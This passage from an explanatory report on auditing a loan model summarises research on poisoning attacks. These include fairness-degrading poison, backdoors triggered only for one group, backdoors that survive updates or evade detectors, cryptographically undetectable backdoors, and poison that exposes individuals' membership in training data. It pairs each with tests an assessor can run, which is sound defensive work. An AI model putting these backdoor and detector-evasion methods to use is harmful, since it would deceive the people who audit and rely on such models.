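Both attacks rely on gradients, which some common models, such as decision trees, do not provide. Chan and Tong removed that requirement in November 2025. Their program trains a stand-in model, finds people whom the stand-in does not yet judge by group, and adds copies of their records with the outcome set to match the group. They proved that enough of these records make naive Bayes, a simple classifier, decide by group alone, so that both fairness measures reach 1. Their experiments used gender as the group and covered 800 German credit records, 1,500 records on drug use and 5,771 from COMPAS. For comparison, they reran a 2021 attack by Mehrabi and colleagues, including a version chosen to preserve accuracy.

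The table gives changes in percentage points, and the share of poison is relative to the clean data.

| Attack | Data | Poison | Change in gap | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solans and colleagues | Synthetic, COMPAS | Varied | Wider (published as graphs only) | Modest, but large for some attacks above 20% poison |
| Van and colleagues, model with a parity limit | COMPAS | 10% | SPD +7.1 | −0.4 |
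| Van and colleagues, model with an equalised odds limit | COMPAS | 10% | EOD +8.7 | −4.2 |
| Chan and Tong | German credit, drug use, COMPAS | 100% | SPD +11 to +79 | −4 to −42 |
| Mehrabi's attack, rerun by Chan and Tong | COMPAS, logistic regression | 100% | SPD +15.5 | −0.3 |

The rows for Van and colleagues show the variant that changes one entry per record, with the loosest fairness limit they tried. These rows and the last row support the idea that a gap can widen while accuracy barely moves. The rest of the evidence is weaker. Chan and Tong say their poison is a small fraction of the data and has minimal effect on accuracy, but it makes up half of the combined training data in the results they tabulate. With logistic regression on the German credit data, the gap grew by 78 points and accuracy fell by 23.5, a drop any lender would notice. Mehrabi's attack is unreliable, since its accuracy-preserving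 version narrowed the gap by 14 points for a decision tree trained on the German data.

An attack can make a model less fair while improving its accuracy. When Van and colleagues set the strictest of their parity limits for this type of training, the same attack raised accuracy from 76.8% to 79.1% and widened the gap from 9.5 points to 15.9. The limit had probably been reducing the model's accuracy somewhat, and the poison undid part of the limit's effect. A lender that sees better accuracy after loading a new batch should therefore still rerun the fairness test. The experiment may understate the harm, because the team excluded the 40% of records that were hardest to classify from the test set. A tilted boundary mostly harms people near it, and many of them were in the excluded records.

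Van and colleagues used about 211 poisoned records, which is comparable to the number some backdoors have needed but a far larger share of the data, at 10% of the clean records. Cutting the poison to 2.5% barely changed the gap, although the team had aimed that attack mainly at accuracy. If the share matters more than the number, a saboteur would have to forge about 5,000 of the lender's 50,000 records, and a random audit of 1,000 would include about 100 of them. Poisoning on that scale should be one of the easier kinds to find, as long as the records are false.

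### Backdoors that discriminate only when triggered

A saboteur can avoid a visible gap between groups by making the unfairness depend on a trigger. An ordinary backdoor does not create this kind of unfairness, because it affects every group alike. Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024), in *BadFair*, found that adding the trigger only to one group's training examples was not enough. Their model learned to respond to the trigger regardless of group, so the backdoor worked on 97.6% of the chosen group's inputs and 97.4% of everyone else's. They then added the trigger to examples from other groups too, but kept the correct labels on those examples. This taught the model to respond to the trigger only in combination with the chosen group. The backdoor's success rate fell to 24.4% outside that group. It also fell within the group, but a better choice of trigger words restored most of it.

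The tests covered three text classification tasks, which were recognising toxic comments, judging the sentiment of tweets and sorting news stories by subject. In the toxicity task, the backdoor made the model classify toxic comments about Jewish people as harmless. Across the tests, the attack's success rate in the chosen group averaged 88.7%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by an average of 1.2 points. One toxicity model was trained on data that was 15% poisoned. Its accuracy gap between groups was 3.2 points on ordinary comments, compared with 2.7 for a clean model, and rose to 45.5 points when the trigger was present.

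Such a model passes an ordinary fairness audit because the audit uses ordinary inputs. For example, the lender's model might refuse applicants from the smaller group who ask for exactly 7,313 pounds. If one application in 10,000 asks for that amount, a test set of 1,200 has about an 11% chance of containing at least one. Even if one came from the smaller group, a single extra refusal among that group's 200 applicants would lower its approval rate by only half a percentage point. A larger test set of the same kind would not help much, since the trigger would be just as rare.

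Two standard backdoor detectors did little better than guessing when Xue and colleagues tested each on 50 clean and 50 backdoored models. They classified 54% and 58% of the models correctly, although both had scored at least 94% against ordinary backdoors. The detectors search for a trigger that works on everybody, and this backdoor's trigger didn't. When the team changed one detector to search for triggers group by group, it classified 14 of 20 models correctly. Guessing would do at least that well about one time in 17, so the group-by-group search needs a larger trial.

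Later work tested whether updates remove such a backdoor. Many firms keep training a model on new data after they deploy it (*continual learning*), and earlier studies had found that this tends to gradually remove backdoors. In *Anchoring Bias* (August 2026), Luo and Shu reported a fairness backdoor designed to survive these updates. They worked with *multimodal* models, which take both images and text, and poisoned 10% of the training data. The trigger was a faint pattern across the whole image plus some added words in the question. During the attack, they repeatedly updated the model on clean data from the same field and readjusted the trigger so that it relied on features that updates don't change.

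One test used photographs of skin lesions and a trigger intended to make the model wrongly answer "melanoma" for women. In the largest model, with seven billion weights, the trigger produced a 49-point gap in accuracy between men and women. After two rounds of updates, the gap was still 28 to 33 points, depending on the update method. With an adapted version of the BadFair attack, used for comparison, the gap had fallen to between 6 and 7 points. On images without the trigger, the updated model's gap was below 2 points.

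An ordinary audit would still have caught some of these models. Before the updates, the same model had a gap of about 8 points on clean images. A smaller model from another developer had a gap of 10 to 11 points on clean images even after both updates, and a gap of about 70 points on triggered images. An assessor who saw only the clean figures would have reason to investigate, but would not know how much larger the gap was on triggered images.

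Neither defence that Luo and Shu tried removed the backdoor. After they filtered out training examples with unusual internal signals, the triggered gap grew from 7.7 to 16.1 points over the updates. Deleting 30% of the model's less active units cut the final gap from 14.6 to 5.7 points. Replaying old training data during updates, which developers do to preserve what a model learned earlier, appeared to strengthen the backdoor, with a final gap of 71 points. That comparison is hard to interpret because the paper reports gaps of 58 to 69 points for the other update methods in the same comparison, but 28 to 33 points elsewhere for what seems to be the same model and data.

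The attack also has limits. The attacker controlled all of the original training and correctly guessed what kind of data the victim would use later. On skin images from a different group of patients, the trigger produced a gap of only about 5 to 12 points. The experiments covered only classification, not open-ended answers.

### Tests that an ordinary audit leaves out

A backdoor that discriminates harms applicants only if its trigger appears in their applications. Either the saboteur inserts the trigger, for instance as a broker who fills in forms, or it is something applicants supply themselves. In both cases it makes sense to test the lender's live decisions, because the applications behind them contain whatever triggers people have used.

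The assessor can calculate the approval gap separately for each broker, branch and website instead of for the whole loan book, because a 25-point gap at one broker may not show up in a national average. With many brokers, some will show large gaps by chance, so the assessor should check whether a suspicious gap recurs in later applications before accusing anyone.

The assessor should check how often people in each group naturally have a feature suspected of triggering a backdoor. *FIDA* (2026) describes backdoors in face-recognition models that respond to glasses, facial hair, lip colour or eyebrow appearance. Some people will activate these backdoors unknowingly, and one group may be overrepresented among them. The study measured how well the attack worked in five racial groups but not how often people activated it by accident. It also warns that a detector that flags such features could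 raise more false alarms for some groups than others, so the assessor should record false alarms by group too.

The search that tries every whole-pound amount on one refused application must also start from approved applications in every group instead, because the sign of a discriminating backdoor is an approval that turns into a refusal for one group but not for another. Trying all 25,000 amounts on 20 approved applications from each of two groups takes a million queries, which is practical for a small credit model. The assessor should compare refusal rates over all 20 applications in each group rather than rely on one matched pair, because in the BadFair experiments the trigger also worked on 9% to 27% of inputs from outside the chosen group and failed on some inside it.

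All these test results stop being valid when the lender updates the model. In the skin-lesion study, the clean gap shrank from about 8 points to below 2 over two updates, but the backdoor survived. An assessor who tested only the latest version would therefore have seen less cause for concern than one who had tested the original.

### Telling tampering from bias already in the data

Suppose the assessor has confirmed that the lender's gap grew from 5 points to 25 after the supplier's new batch. The next step is to retrain the model without the batch, using the same settings and several random seeds. If the gap returns to about 5 points each time, the batch caused the change. If it stays near 25, the assessor should look at what else changed, including the code and the lender's own protections. Some protections reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones.

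A batch can cause unfair decisions even if nobody tampered with it. For example, it might cover a district where a large employer closed and many people in the smaller group really did default. To check for tampering, the assessor compares a sample of those defaults with records outside the file. Loans with no borrower, or loans marked "defaulted" that the borrower repaid, show that the records are false. Copies of one record that differ only in the outcome are another warning sign, especially if the outcome varies with the group, because Chan and Tong's method produces such records.

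False records can be honest mistakes. Solans and colleagues point out that people who label data may make systematic errors about one group, and that a few wrong labels can do the same harm as an attack. Access logs may show who changed an outcome and when. Without them, the assessor can report that the records are wrong but cannot explain why.

Finding an input that turns a model against one group doesn't by itself prove that someone planted the behaviour. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) describes an attack that exploits demographic bias already present in a model, without access to its training data or weights. A trigger looks like stronger evidence of sabotage when old prejudice is unlikely to explain it, as with a model that singles out loans of 7,313 pounds.

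Examining a file cannot always show whether it was deliberately poisoned or skewed through carelessness. For example, a supplier might send only genuine loan records but select them to harm a group. Tracing the records would find nothing wrong, because every loan has a real borrower and a true outcome, and a careless supplier could have sent the same file. The only useful check is to compare the file with everything the supplier could have sent, such as its complete loan ledger, which a dishonest supplier is unlikely to provide.

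The version of this attack that Van and colleagues tested either had little effect or substantially reduced accuracy. On models with the loosest parity limit, chosen genuine records raised the gap from 17.5 points to 19.5. Records drawn at random from the same pool raised it to 18.7. On models with the strictest equalised odds limit for the same type of training, the chosen records raised the gap from 8.2 points to 18.5 but also lowered accuracy by almost 15 points. These results come from one dataset and one type of classifier, so a better attack may exist.

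The other hopeless case is when the training labels record human judgements instead of events. A bank statement shows whether a borrower repaid, but no comparable record shows whether a loan officer was right to mark an applicant "unsuitable" in 2015. Without a dated copy of the original entries, the lender can't tell a label that a saboteur changed last month from one that a prejudiced officer entered years ago.

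In either case, the assessor should record the origin of the gap as *cannot be known* and still report the gap. The model now refuses 36 people in the smaller group who would have repaid. They are worse off whatever the cause, and the lender has to correct those decisions without waiting for an explanation.

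## Testing how easily inputs can fool the model

When poisoning shifts a loan model's decision boundary, it changes who gets a loan and how much an applicant has to alter on the form to get a different decision. Evasion means altering an input so that it crosses the boundary, which takes a smaller change if poisoning has moved the boundary closer to that input.

The applicant whose correct score was 594 got past the lender's cut-off of 600 by moving 2,400 pounds of debt to a second card. A saboteur could get her approved without her help by poisoning the training data until the model gives people like her a score of 600. They could also split the work, with the saboteur raising such scores by three points and the applicant moving just enough debt to gain the other three. Her form would then look more ordinary than if she had moved the full 2,400 pounds, and the model would misjudge fewer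 other people than if the saboteur had done everything.

### Attacking the input and the model together

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, measured how much an attacker gains by splitting the work. Write x for the altered input, t for the wrong answer the attacker wants, and θ for the model's weights. The attacker looks for the x and θ that minimise

ℓ(x, t; θ) + λ·ℓ_f(x) + ν·ℓ_s(θ).

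The first term is small when the model gives t a high probability. The second, ℓ_f, is the visible change to the input, which the team measured as the largest change to any pixel. The third, ℓ_s, is the collateral damage, the share of other inputs that the altered model classifies differently from the original model. λ and ν set how much weight the attacker gives to limiting the visible change and the collateral damage, respectively. If ν is very large, the attacker changes only the input, which is evasion, and if λ is very large, the attacker changes only the model, which is poisoning.

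Changing both the input and the model affects fewer other inputs than changing the model alone. If only the model changes, its decision boundary has to bulge out far enough to reach the target input, and every other input inside the bulge changes class too. If the input is also moved halfway toward the boundary, the bulge needs only half the height. Pang and colleagues treat the bulge as a slice off a sphere. By their formula, halving the height of a shallow slice reduces its volume to about 35% of the original when inputs have two features, and to about 2% when they have ten.

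The experiments showed a milder version of this effect. On traffic signs, a small input change removed nearly half of the collateral errors, and it was one-twentieth the size of the change that pure evasion needed. Pure poisoning caused few of these errors to begin with, lowering overall accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points on traffic signs and 1.62 points on photographs of skin lesions.

The skin-lesion model sorts photographs into seven diagnoses. The team set the input and model changes at 0.2 each, on scales where 1 is roughly what a full attack needs when only one of them is changed. Changing only the input gave the attacker's chosen wrong diagnosis an average probability of about 0.25, and changing only the model gave it about 0.4. Changing both gave it more than 0.8, which is more than the two separate figures combined. However, part of the joint attack's advantage over either single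 attack comes from making both changes in full.

A joint attack also splits the evidence of tampering between the input and the model. On everyday photographs, when the attacker relied more on changing the input, the success rate of a detector that looks for altered inputs rose from 17% to 53%, while that of a detector that looks for an unnaturally bent decision boundary fell from 63% to 44%.

Pang and colleagues then put the altered models through adversarial training. On the skin lesions, ordinary evasion then succeeded less than 40% of the time, but the joint attack still succeeded nearly 80% of the time, with input changes about one-thirtieth as large. (The paper's text gives a hundredth, but its table lists limits of 0.03 and 0.001.) If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a change of 0.001 is less than one step of brightness in an ordinary image file, and saving the picture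 could erase it. The joint attack's success probably came mostly from the alteration to the model. An assessor who tested the model only with ordinary attacks would have thought that the retraining had largely succeeded.

The study covered only attackers who know the model's weights and want one particular wrong answer. A more recent paper, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), supports part of its finding by comparing how clean and altered image classifiers respond to inputs containing a trigger. With the trigger, the clean model mistook ships for trucks 33% of the time, and the altered model did so 93% of the time. For one type of blood cell, the figures were 19% and 96%. Altering a model can therefore make an input change far more effective, but this comparison doesn't test the stronger claim that the two together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects.

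### Poisoning a robustness certificate

When an attack on a model fails, the tester may simply have searched badly. A robustness certificate is stronger evidence, because it guarantees that no input change below a stated size can alter the answer. One common method, *randomised smoothing*, adds random noise to the input many times and takes the model's most frequent answer. If that answer wins by a wide margin, a small change to the input cannot overturn the vote. For noise with standard deviation σ, the safe distance, or *certified radius*, is

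R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ at 0.25, a vote of 98% to 2% gives a radius of 0.51. A vote of 60% to 40% gives only 0.06.

Poisoning the training data can shrink a model's certified radius, the size of input change within which its prediction is guaranteed to stay the same. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, changed training pictures of ships too slightly for a person to notice and left the labels correct. They then trained models on noisy copies of the data, a standard preparation for randomized smoothing. Poisoning cut the average certified radius for ships from 0.52 to 0.06, and the share of ships that the smoothed model classified correctly from 86% to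 27%. Across three training methods, several noise levels and a second dataset of handwritten digits, the radius for the targeted class fell by between 25% and 89%.

The attacker had to account for the defence when designing the poison. Poison designed against ordinary training cut an ordinary model's accuracy on ships from 93% to below 1%, but it lowered a noise-trained model's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

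The certificates were still correct, since the poisoned model resisted only tiny changes. An assessor can therefore detect this attack by comparing each class's radius with that of a clean model. If ships were one of ten classes and the other nine kept a radius of 0.52, the overall average would fall only to 0.47.

These certificates cover changes to an input, and a different kind covers changes to the training data. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes methods that guarantee a prediction would stay the same if someone had modified a stated amount of the training data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds how far poisoning can affect training. Neither kind implies the other, so a lender worried about both attacks would need both.

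### Triggers that outsiders can find

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, found that someone who did not plant a backdoor can still exploit it. They attacked backdoored image classifiers without access to the original triggers or the training data. They generated adversarial examples for a smoothed copy of each model, and a person picked out the odd-looking patches in them to use as new triggers. In one two-class model, the original trigger worked on 91.6% of images and a new one on 98.8%. In a five-class model, the figures were 72.6% and 89.2%. Patches made the same way from clean classifiers caused few errors.

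That contrast between clean and poisoned models can serve as a test. Sun and colleagues asked 15 volunteers, who knew some machine learning but nothing about backdoors, to identify which of 50 models were poisoned. Those who used the method were right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw ordinary adversarial examples and 52% for those who saw maps of the pixels that mattered most. Each group had only five people, and the models came from the easiest round of a public benchmark. The researchers' own triggers worked 99% of the time in that round and 82% in the hardest. The method also assumes the trigger is a patch, so it doesn't directly apply to a filter or a faint pattern over the whole image.

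Later work found that such substitute triggers can still work after a repair. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) tested three defences on image classifiers, using four kinds of backdoor attack. Even where a defence had cut the original trigger's success to the level of random guessing, alternative triggers worked more than 90% of the time. Some of these successes may be ordinary evasion, which can fool clean models too. To distinguish evasion from use of the backdoor, the team checked whether the new triggers pushed the model's internal signals in the same direction as the original. For the lender, blocking applications for exactly 7,313 pounds might therefore leave other ways to set off the same backdoor.

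Sun and colleagues concluded that the backdoor in a poisoned classifier is not secret. Their conclusion fits the attacks they tested, but an attacker can use cryptography to build backdoors that outsiders can neither find nor copy.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use an example close to the lender's in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. A bank pays an outside firm to train its loan classifier. The firm plants a backdoor, then sells customers advice on which digits to change in their applications to get approved.

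"Undetectable" here means that no algorithm with a realistic running time can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. The *black-box* definition covers testers who can only submit inputs and read the answers. The *white-box* definition covers testers who also have the weights and the training data.

The black-box construction works for any classifier. It assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Such functions make it possible to build digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The saboteur adds a routine to the model that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the routine overrides the model's answer. A tester without the key cannot find an input that triggers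 the routine, and seeing other people's triggered applications doesn't help anyone forge a new one. Someone who reads the model's code might still notice the routine.

One of the white-box constructions assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard to solve. New encryption standards rely on closely related problems. The construction applies to a simple network whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers. The saboteur replaces them with numbers that look random but follow a secret pattern, and adding the pattern to any input reverses the decision. The data and training code remain exactly as the lender approved them. Repeating the training with the same random numbers would reproduce the backdoor, so a lender that checks the model this way has to generate its own.

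These constructions undermine robustness testing in general. Suppose a training method always produces models with no adversarial examples, and a saboteur can plant an undetectable backdoor in such a model. The backdoored model then has an adversarial example near every input, because a small change to any input can trigger the backdoor. Yet it must pass every practical test that the clean model passes, since a test that distinguished the two would detect the backdoor. Smoothing avoids this problem because it changes the model's outputs instead of detecting the backdoor, but it only protects against input changes smaller than the certified radius.

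The theory doesn't yet cover most real models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box proof applies only to single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* claims to extend the guarantee to modern image classifiers. But the overall accuracy of the model that confused ships with trucks also fell from 94% to 91%, and a comparison with a clean version of the model might reveal the drop. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working signature backdoor for image classification, but it needs a lot of extra computing and stays hidden only if users cannot inspect the model.

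Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that outsiders can efficiently produce adversarial examples at least as strong as those from the 2022 lattice backdoor, so its secret key gives the saboteur no special power. Their own backdoor works in deep networks that meet certain conditions, including a fixed random first layer, and even unlimited computing power would barely help a tester recognise it. It does something different from the 2022 backdoor, as its key lets the holder find very different inputs that get almost identical outputs. In principle, this could give a bad application the score of a good one.

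A small credit model's inputs may carry too little information for the signature version. A loan amount in whole pounds up to 25,000 carries fewer than 15 bits, so ten such fields carry fewer than 150, and one common type of signature takes 512. The risk is greater for models that take images, documents or hundreds of precise figures as input.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a backdoor planted only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot have this kind of secrecy. If the model learned from those examples what counts as a trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too. The proof doesn't cover backdoors written directly into the weights, so the lender has more reason to fear a cryptographic backdoor in its downloaded model than in the supplier's file. The proof also assumes that the defender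 already has examples of triggered inputs, which assessors rarely do, and it doesn't show that anyone can detect the backdoor.

### Running the test on the lender's model

The assessor first needs a clean reference model. As in the fairness check, the lender can retrain several times with the same settings, here using only records it has traced to real loans and a new random seed for each run. If the reference starts from the same downloaded weights as the suspect model, it may have the same backdoor, and the comparison then tests only the training data.

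Next, the assessor decides which input changes count as evasion. An applicant who pays off a debt becomes less risky to lend to, so the model may be right to approve her afterwards. Moving debt between cards or asking for a few pounds more or less leaves the risk about the same. The assessor should try changes of many sizes and record the smallest one that reverses each decision.

Suppose the assessor takes 1,000 refused applications, 100 of them from sole traders, and moves debt between cards in steps of 50 pounds. Testing moves of up to 2,500 pounds takes at most 50,000 queries per model. The invented results in the table count the refusals that turn into approvals.

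| Debt moved, up to | All 1,000, clean reference | All 1,000, suspect model | 100 sole traders, clean reference | 100 sole traders, suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 pounds | 20 | 40 | 2 | 22 |
| 1,000 pounds | 91 | 122 | 10 | 41 |
| 2,500 pounds | 241 | 274 | 25 | 58 |

With a change of 2,500 pounds, the two models' totals for all applicants are close enough that the difference could come from ordinary variation between training runs. With a change of 250 pounds, the suspect model approves 22 sole traders and the reference model approves 2, which is very unlikely to be chance. Small changes are the most informative because large ones fool even a clean model. The assessor should also count approvals that turn into refusals and report them separately, since a saboteur may want only one kind of error. If the model has more than two possible answers, the assessor should report figures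 for each class.

For a model with hundreds of inputs, the assessor needs a program that uses the model's gradients to search for the most damaging change. A weak program will make the model look more robust than it is. If the lender uses smoothing, the certified radius for each class belongs in the report next to the attack results.

If the lender responds with adversarial training, which can make training records easier to identify, the assessor should repeat the whole comparison. Any input that fooled the earlier version is worth retrying, because in the 2019 skin-lesion experiments the inputs prepared for the joint attack kept working after most new attacks had failed. For language models, the assessor should also compare how often the suspect and reference models refuse harmful requests, since altering a model can weaken its refusals.

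If the two models perform alike, the assessor can fairly report that "moving up to 250 pounds between cards reversed no more refusals than in a clean model." This finding doesn't rule out a trigger in a field the assessor didn't vary, a change larger than any the assessor tried, an input that someone prepared together with the model, or a backdoor that needs a secret key.

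## Testing whether poisoned training data exposes other people's records

A dishonest data supplier may be more interested in learning who has borrowed from the lender than in winning loans. Suppose the supplier's owner has a neighbour's financial details and wants to know whether the neighbour is one of the lender's customers. Anyone with those details could submit them to the finished model and study its output, but the owner can also add records to the training file beforehand. Membership inference tests usually assume that the attacker could not influence the training data. An assessor who makes that assumption about a model built on bought records may report far less leakage than the supplier could cause.

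### The likelihood-ratio test

The simplest attack judges every record's loss against the same average. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that setting the threshold separately for each record greatly improves the test. The usual way to do this is the *likelihood-ratio test* described in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021). It compares two explanations of the model's answer: that the training data included the record, and that it did not. For a neighbour who repaid his loan, the steps are:

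1. Train shadow models on random samples of similar loans, half of them with his record and half without.
2. Ask each shadow model for the probability p that he repays, and convert it to log(p ÷ (1 − p)). After this conversion the values roughly follow a bell curve, according to *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026).
3. Fit one bell curve to the values from models that had his record and another to the rest. This takes four numbers, a mean and a variance for each curve.
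4. Submit his application to the lender's model, convert the answer in the same way to get φ, and compute Λ = p_in(φ) ÷ p_out(φ), the height of the "with" curve at φ divided by the height of the "without" curve.
5. Call him a member if Λ exceeds a threshold, chosen to give the required false-positive rate.

Suppose the shadow models typically give him a score of 0.80 when trained without his record and 0.96 when trained with it. On the converted scale, the two curves centre on 1.39 and 3.18, and we assume each has a standard deviation of 0.7. The lender's model gives him 0.97, or 3.48 on the converted scale, which is about 79 times as likely under the "with" curve as under the "without" curve. But about 1.4 in every 1,000 models trained without his record would also give him a score at least this high, so the test would flag his record as training data at a false-positive rate of 1% but narrowly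 miss it at 0.1%.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no other test of the same answer finds more members at a given false-positive rate, provided both curves are accurate. Their accuracy depends on how closely the shadow models' training matches the lender's.

### How poison makes one record decisive

Tramèr and colleagues explained in 2022 that the attacker has to raise a record's *influence*, meaning the difference that the genuine record makes to the model's behaviour. Adding extra correct copies of the neighbour's record would not do this. The model would become very confident about him, but it would be just as confident if his own record were missing, so the two curves would move closer together. Influence in this sense is close to memorisation, though Tramèr and colleagues use "memorisation" more loosely, to mean that a model is very confident about a record, whether or not the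 genuine one was in the training data.

They proved this for the *nearest-neighbour classifier*, which stores its training records and labels a new case by a majority vote of the k most similar ones. In an example with k = 3, the supplier adds three records: the neighbour's application marked "repaid", the same application marked "defaulted", and a near-copy, with income one pound higher, also marked "defaulted". He then submits the neighbour's exact application.

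| Vote | If the neighbour's record is in the data | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Repaid | Repaid |
| Exact copy with the wrong outcome | Defaulted | Defaulted |
| Next most similar record | Repaid (his own record) | Defaulted (the near-copy) |
| Majority | Repaid | Defaulted |

The two exact copies cancel out, so the third vote decides the result. The neighbour's record supplies that vote if it is in the data, because it matches the application exactly and the near-copy does not. One query therefore shows with certainty whether the neighbour's record is in the data. If the supplier had added three correct copies instead, the classifier would have returned "repaid" in both cases, and the supplier would have learned nothing.

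For any odd k, the attacker adds k − 1 exact copies of the application, half with each outcome, plus the near-copy. The proof requires that no other training record is as close to the application as the near-copy. If another borrower had filled in an identical form and repaid, the classifier would output "repaid" even without the neighbour's record.

For some people, poisoning creates a leak that did not exist before. Suppose the neighbour's application sits deep in a cluster of similar borrowers who all repaid. Removing his record would not change the unpoisoned classifier's answer for any application, so no number of queries would tell an outsider whether his record was in the training data. With three poisoned records in that data, the outsider can find out with one query. Tramèr and colleagues proved a similar result for the support vector machine, another simple classifier, but only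 for certain records at the edge of their class.

### Mislabelled copies in neural networks

An exact tie-break is unlikely in a neural network because it doesn't count votes and its training is random. Tramèr and colleagues found that a cruder method works well. They add several copies of the target record, all with the same wrong label. The network learns to predict that label for the input, so the genuine record has a large loss if it is also in the training data. That loss strongly affects the weights during training, so the finished model differs noticeably depending on whether the genuine record was included.

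One target was a photograph of a ship. Unpoisoned models gave the label "ship" a probability of at least 99.98% whether or not they had trained on the picture. The team then added 16 copies with a wrong label to the training data. Poisoned models that had also trained on the correctly labelled original gave "ship" a probability between 0.4% and 28.5%, while the others gave it at most 2.4%. A probability above 2.4% therefore showed that a poisoned model had trained on the original.

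The 2022 experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, public sets of 50,000 small photographs each, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. For each set, the team trained 128 models on random halves of the photographs, then treated each model in turn as the victim and the other 127 as shadow models.

| Pictures under attack | Poison | Members identified without poison | Members identified with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
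| 250 random pictures, 10 classes | 8 copies of each | 7% | 59% |
| 250 random pictures, 100 classes | Up to 16 copies of each | 22% | 69% |
| Safest 5%, 10 classes | 4 copies of each | 0.1% | 43% |
| Most exposed 5%, 10 classes | 4 copies of each | 73% | Little change |
| Everyone else's pictures, 10 classes | Half of all the data | 9% | 16% |

All the figures are true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Eight copies made up 0.03% of each model's training data. When the test identified half of the targeted members, it also wrongly flagged 24% of non-members without poisoning and 0.05% with poisoning.

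Poisoning increased exposure most for the records that had been safest. Before the poisoning, the test identified these pictures no better than guessing, which would find 0.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. People who resemble many others have usually been the hardest to identify, but a supplier who targets one of them can remove most of that protection.

Attacking all 250 pictures at once took up to 4,000 mislabelled copies and lowered the models' accuracy from 92% to 88%. An attack on one person would need only a handful of copies. Pictures that the team had not targeted leaked as much as before, so an assessor who tests a random sample of borrowers could easily miss an attack on somebody outside the sample.

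The untargeted attack in the last row is much weaker. The attacker supplies as many records as the honest party and gives them all the same label. This is a real concern in the setting the team had in mind, where two hospitals pool their data, but a lender would notice if all 20,000 loans from one supplier were labeled as defaults.

Several changes made the attack less effective. When the four copies of a picture each carried a different wrong label, the test did worse at low false-positive rates than with no poison. The model learned to spread its probability almost evenly across the classes, and one genuine record hardly changes that. The lender can't count on this happening, because a model that predicts "repaid" or "defaulted" has only one possible wrong label. Copies with added noise, rotations or other changes also worked less well than exact copies, which helps the lender because exact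 copies are the easiest to find. Capping the loss that any one record can contribute weakened the targeted attack too, though that remedy has its own problems.

The attacker doesn't need the exact record. When the team used a similar photograph of the same kind of object instead of the real target, the true-positive rate fell by a factor of less than 1.6. The attacker doesn't need shadow models either. With 16 mislabelled copies, the poisoned records became similar enough for a single threshold to identify 43% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, whereas a single threshold did no better than guessing without poisoning.

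### Poison with correct labels

A careful lender can look for wrong outcomes, so a stealthier attacker would want correctly labelled poison. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, tested such poison on image classifiers built around a pre-trained *feature extractor*, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers that a small new classifier uses. Each poison was a correctly labelled picture from another class. The team altered it too slightly for people to notice, but enough that the extractor gave it nearly the same numbers as a picture from the target class, so it affected the new classifier like a mislabelled example. The attack targeted all members of a class at once, and the poison equalled 10% of the clean data in the main ten-class tests.

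The team mostly reported the *AUC*, the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a test scores a random member higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On average across five networks on CIFAR-10, the correctly labelled poison raised the AUC of a simple test from 0.64 to 0.85, but the share of members that the test identified at a 1% false-positive rate rose only from 1.2% to 2.1%. Under the likelihood-ratio test, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.70, but that share stayed at about 0.5%, below the 1% expected from guessing. The poison made members as a group easier to distinguish from non-members, but it hardly helped an attacker who wants a confident answer about one person.

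The effect also disappeared when the developer trained the extractor along with the classifier. The average AUC was then 0.59 with or without the correctly labelled poison, while mislabelled poison raised it to 0.91. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows which extractor the victim uses. Even their mislabelled poison had little effect when they made it from a different collection of photographs. A lender that fine-tunes its entire downloaded model is probably at greater risk from records with false outcomes than from disguised but truthful ones.

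### Models that read the records when they answer

Tests on photographs are a poor guide to how these attacks work on loan files. *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, June 2026) provides evidence from tables of records, including 1,000 German credit cases. The researchers attacked TabPFN, a pre-trained model that does not change its weights to fit a customer's data. The customer gives it a table of past cases with known outcomes alongside each new case, and the model uses the pattern in the table to predict the new outcome. This method is called *in-context learning*. A "member" is a person whose record is in that table, and the attacker poisons the table by adding mislabelled copies of that person's row.

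| Dataset | AUC, no poison | AUC, 20 copies | Members identified at 1% false positives, no poison | Same, 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.66 | 1.00 | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Blood Transfusion | 0.60 | 0.83 | 1.1% | 15.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.68 | 1.00 | 6.6% | 98.2% |
| Vehicle | 0.98 | 1.00 | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| KC1 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 10.0% | 67.0% |
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.96 | 17.3% | 75.4% |

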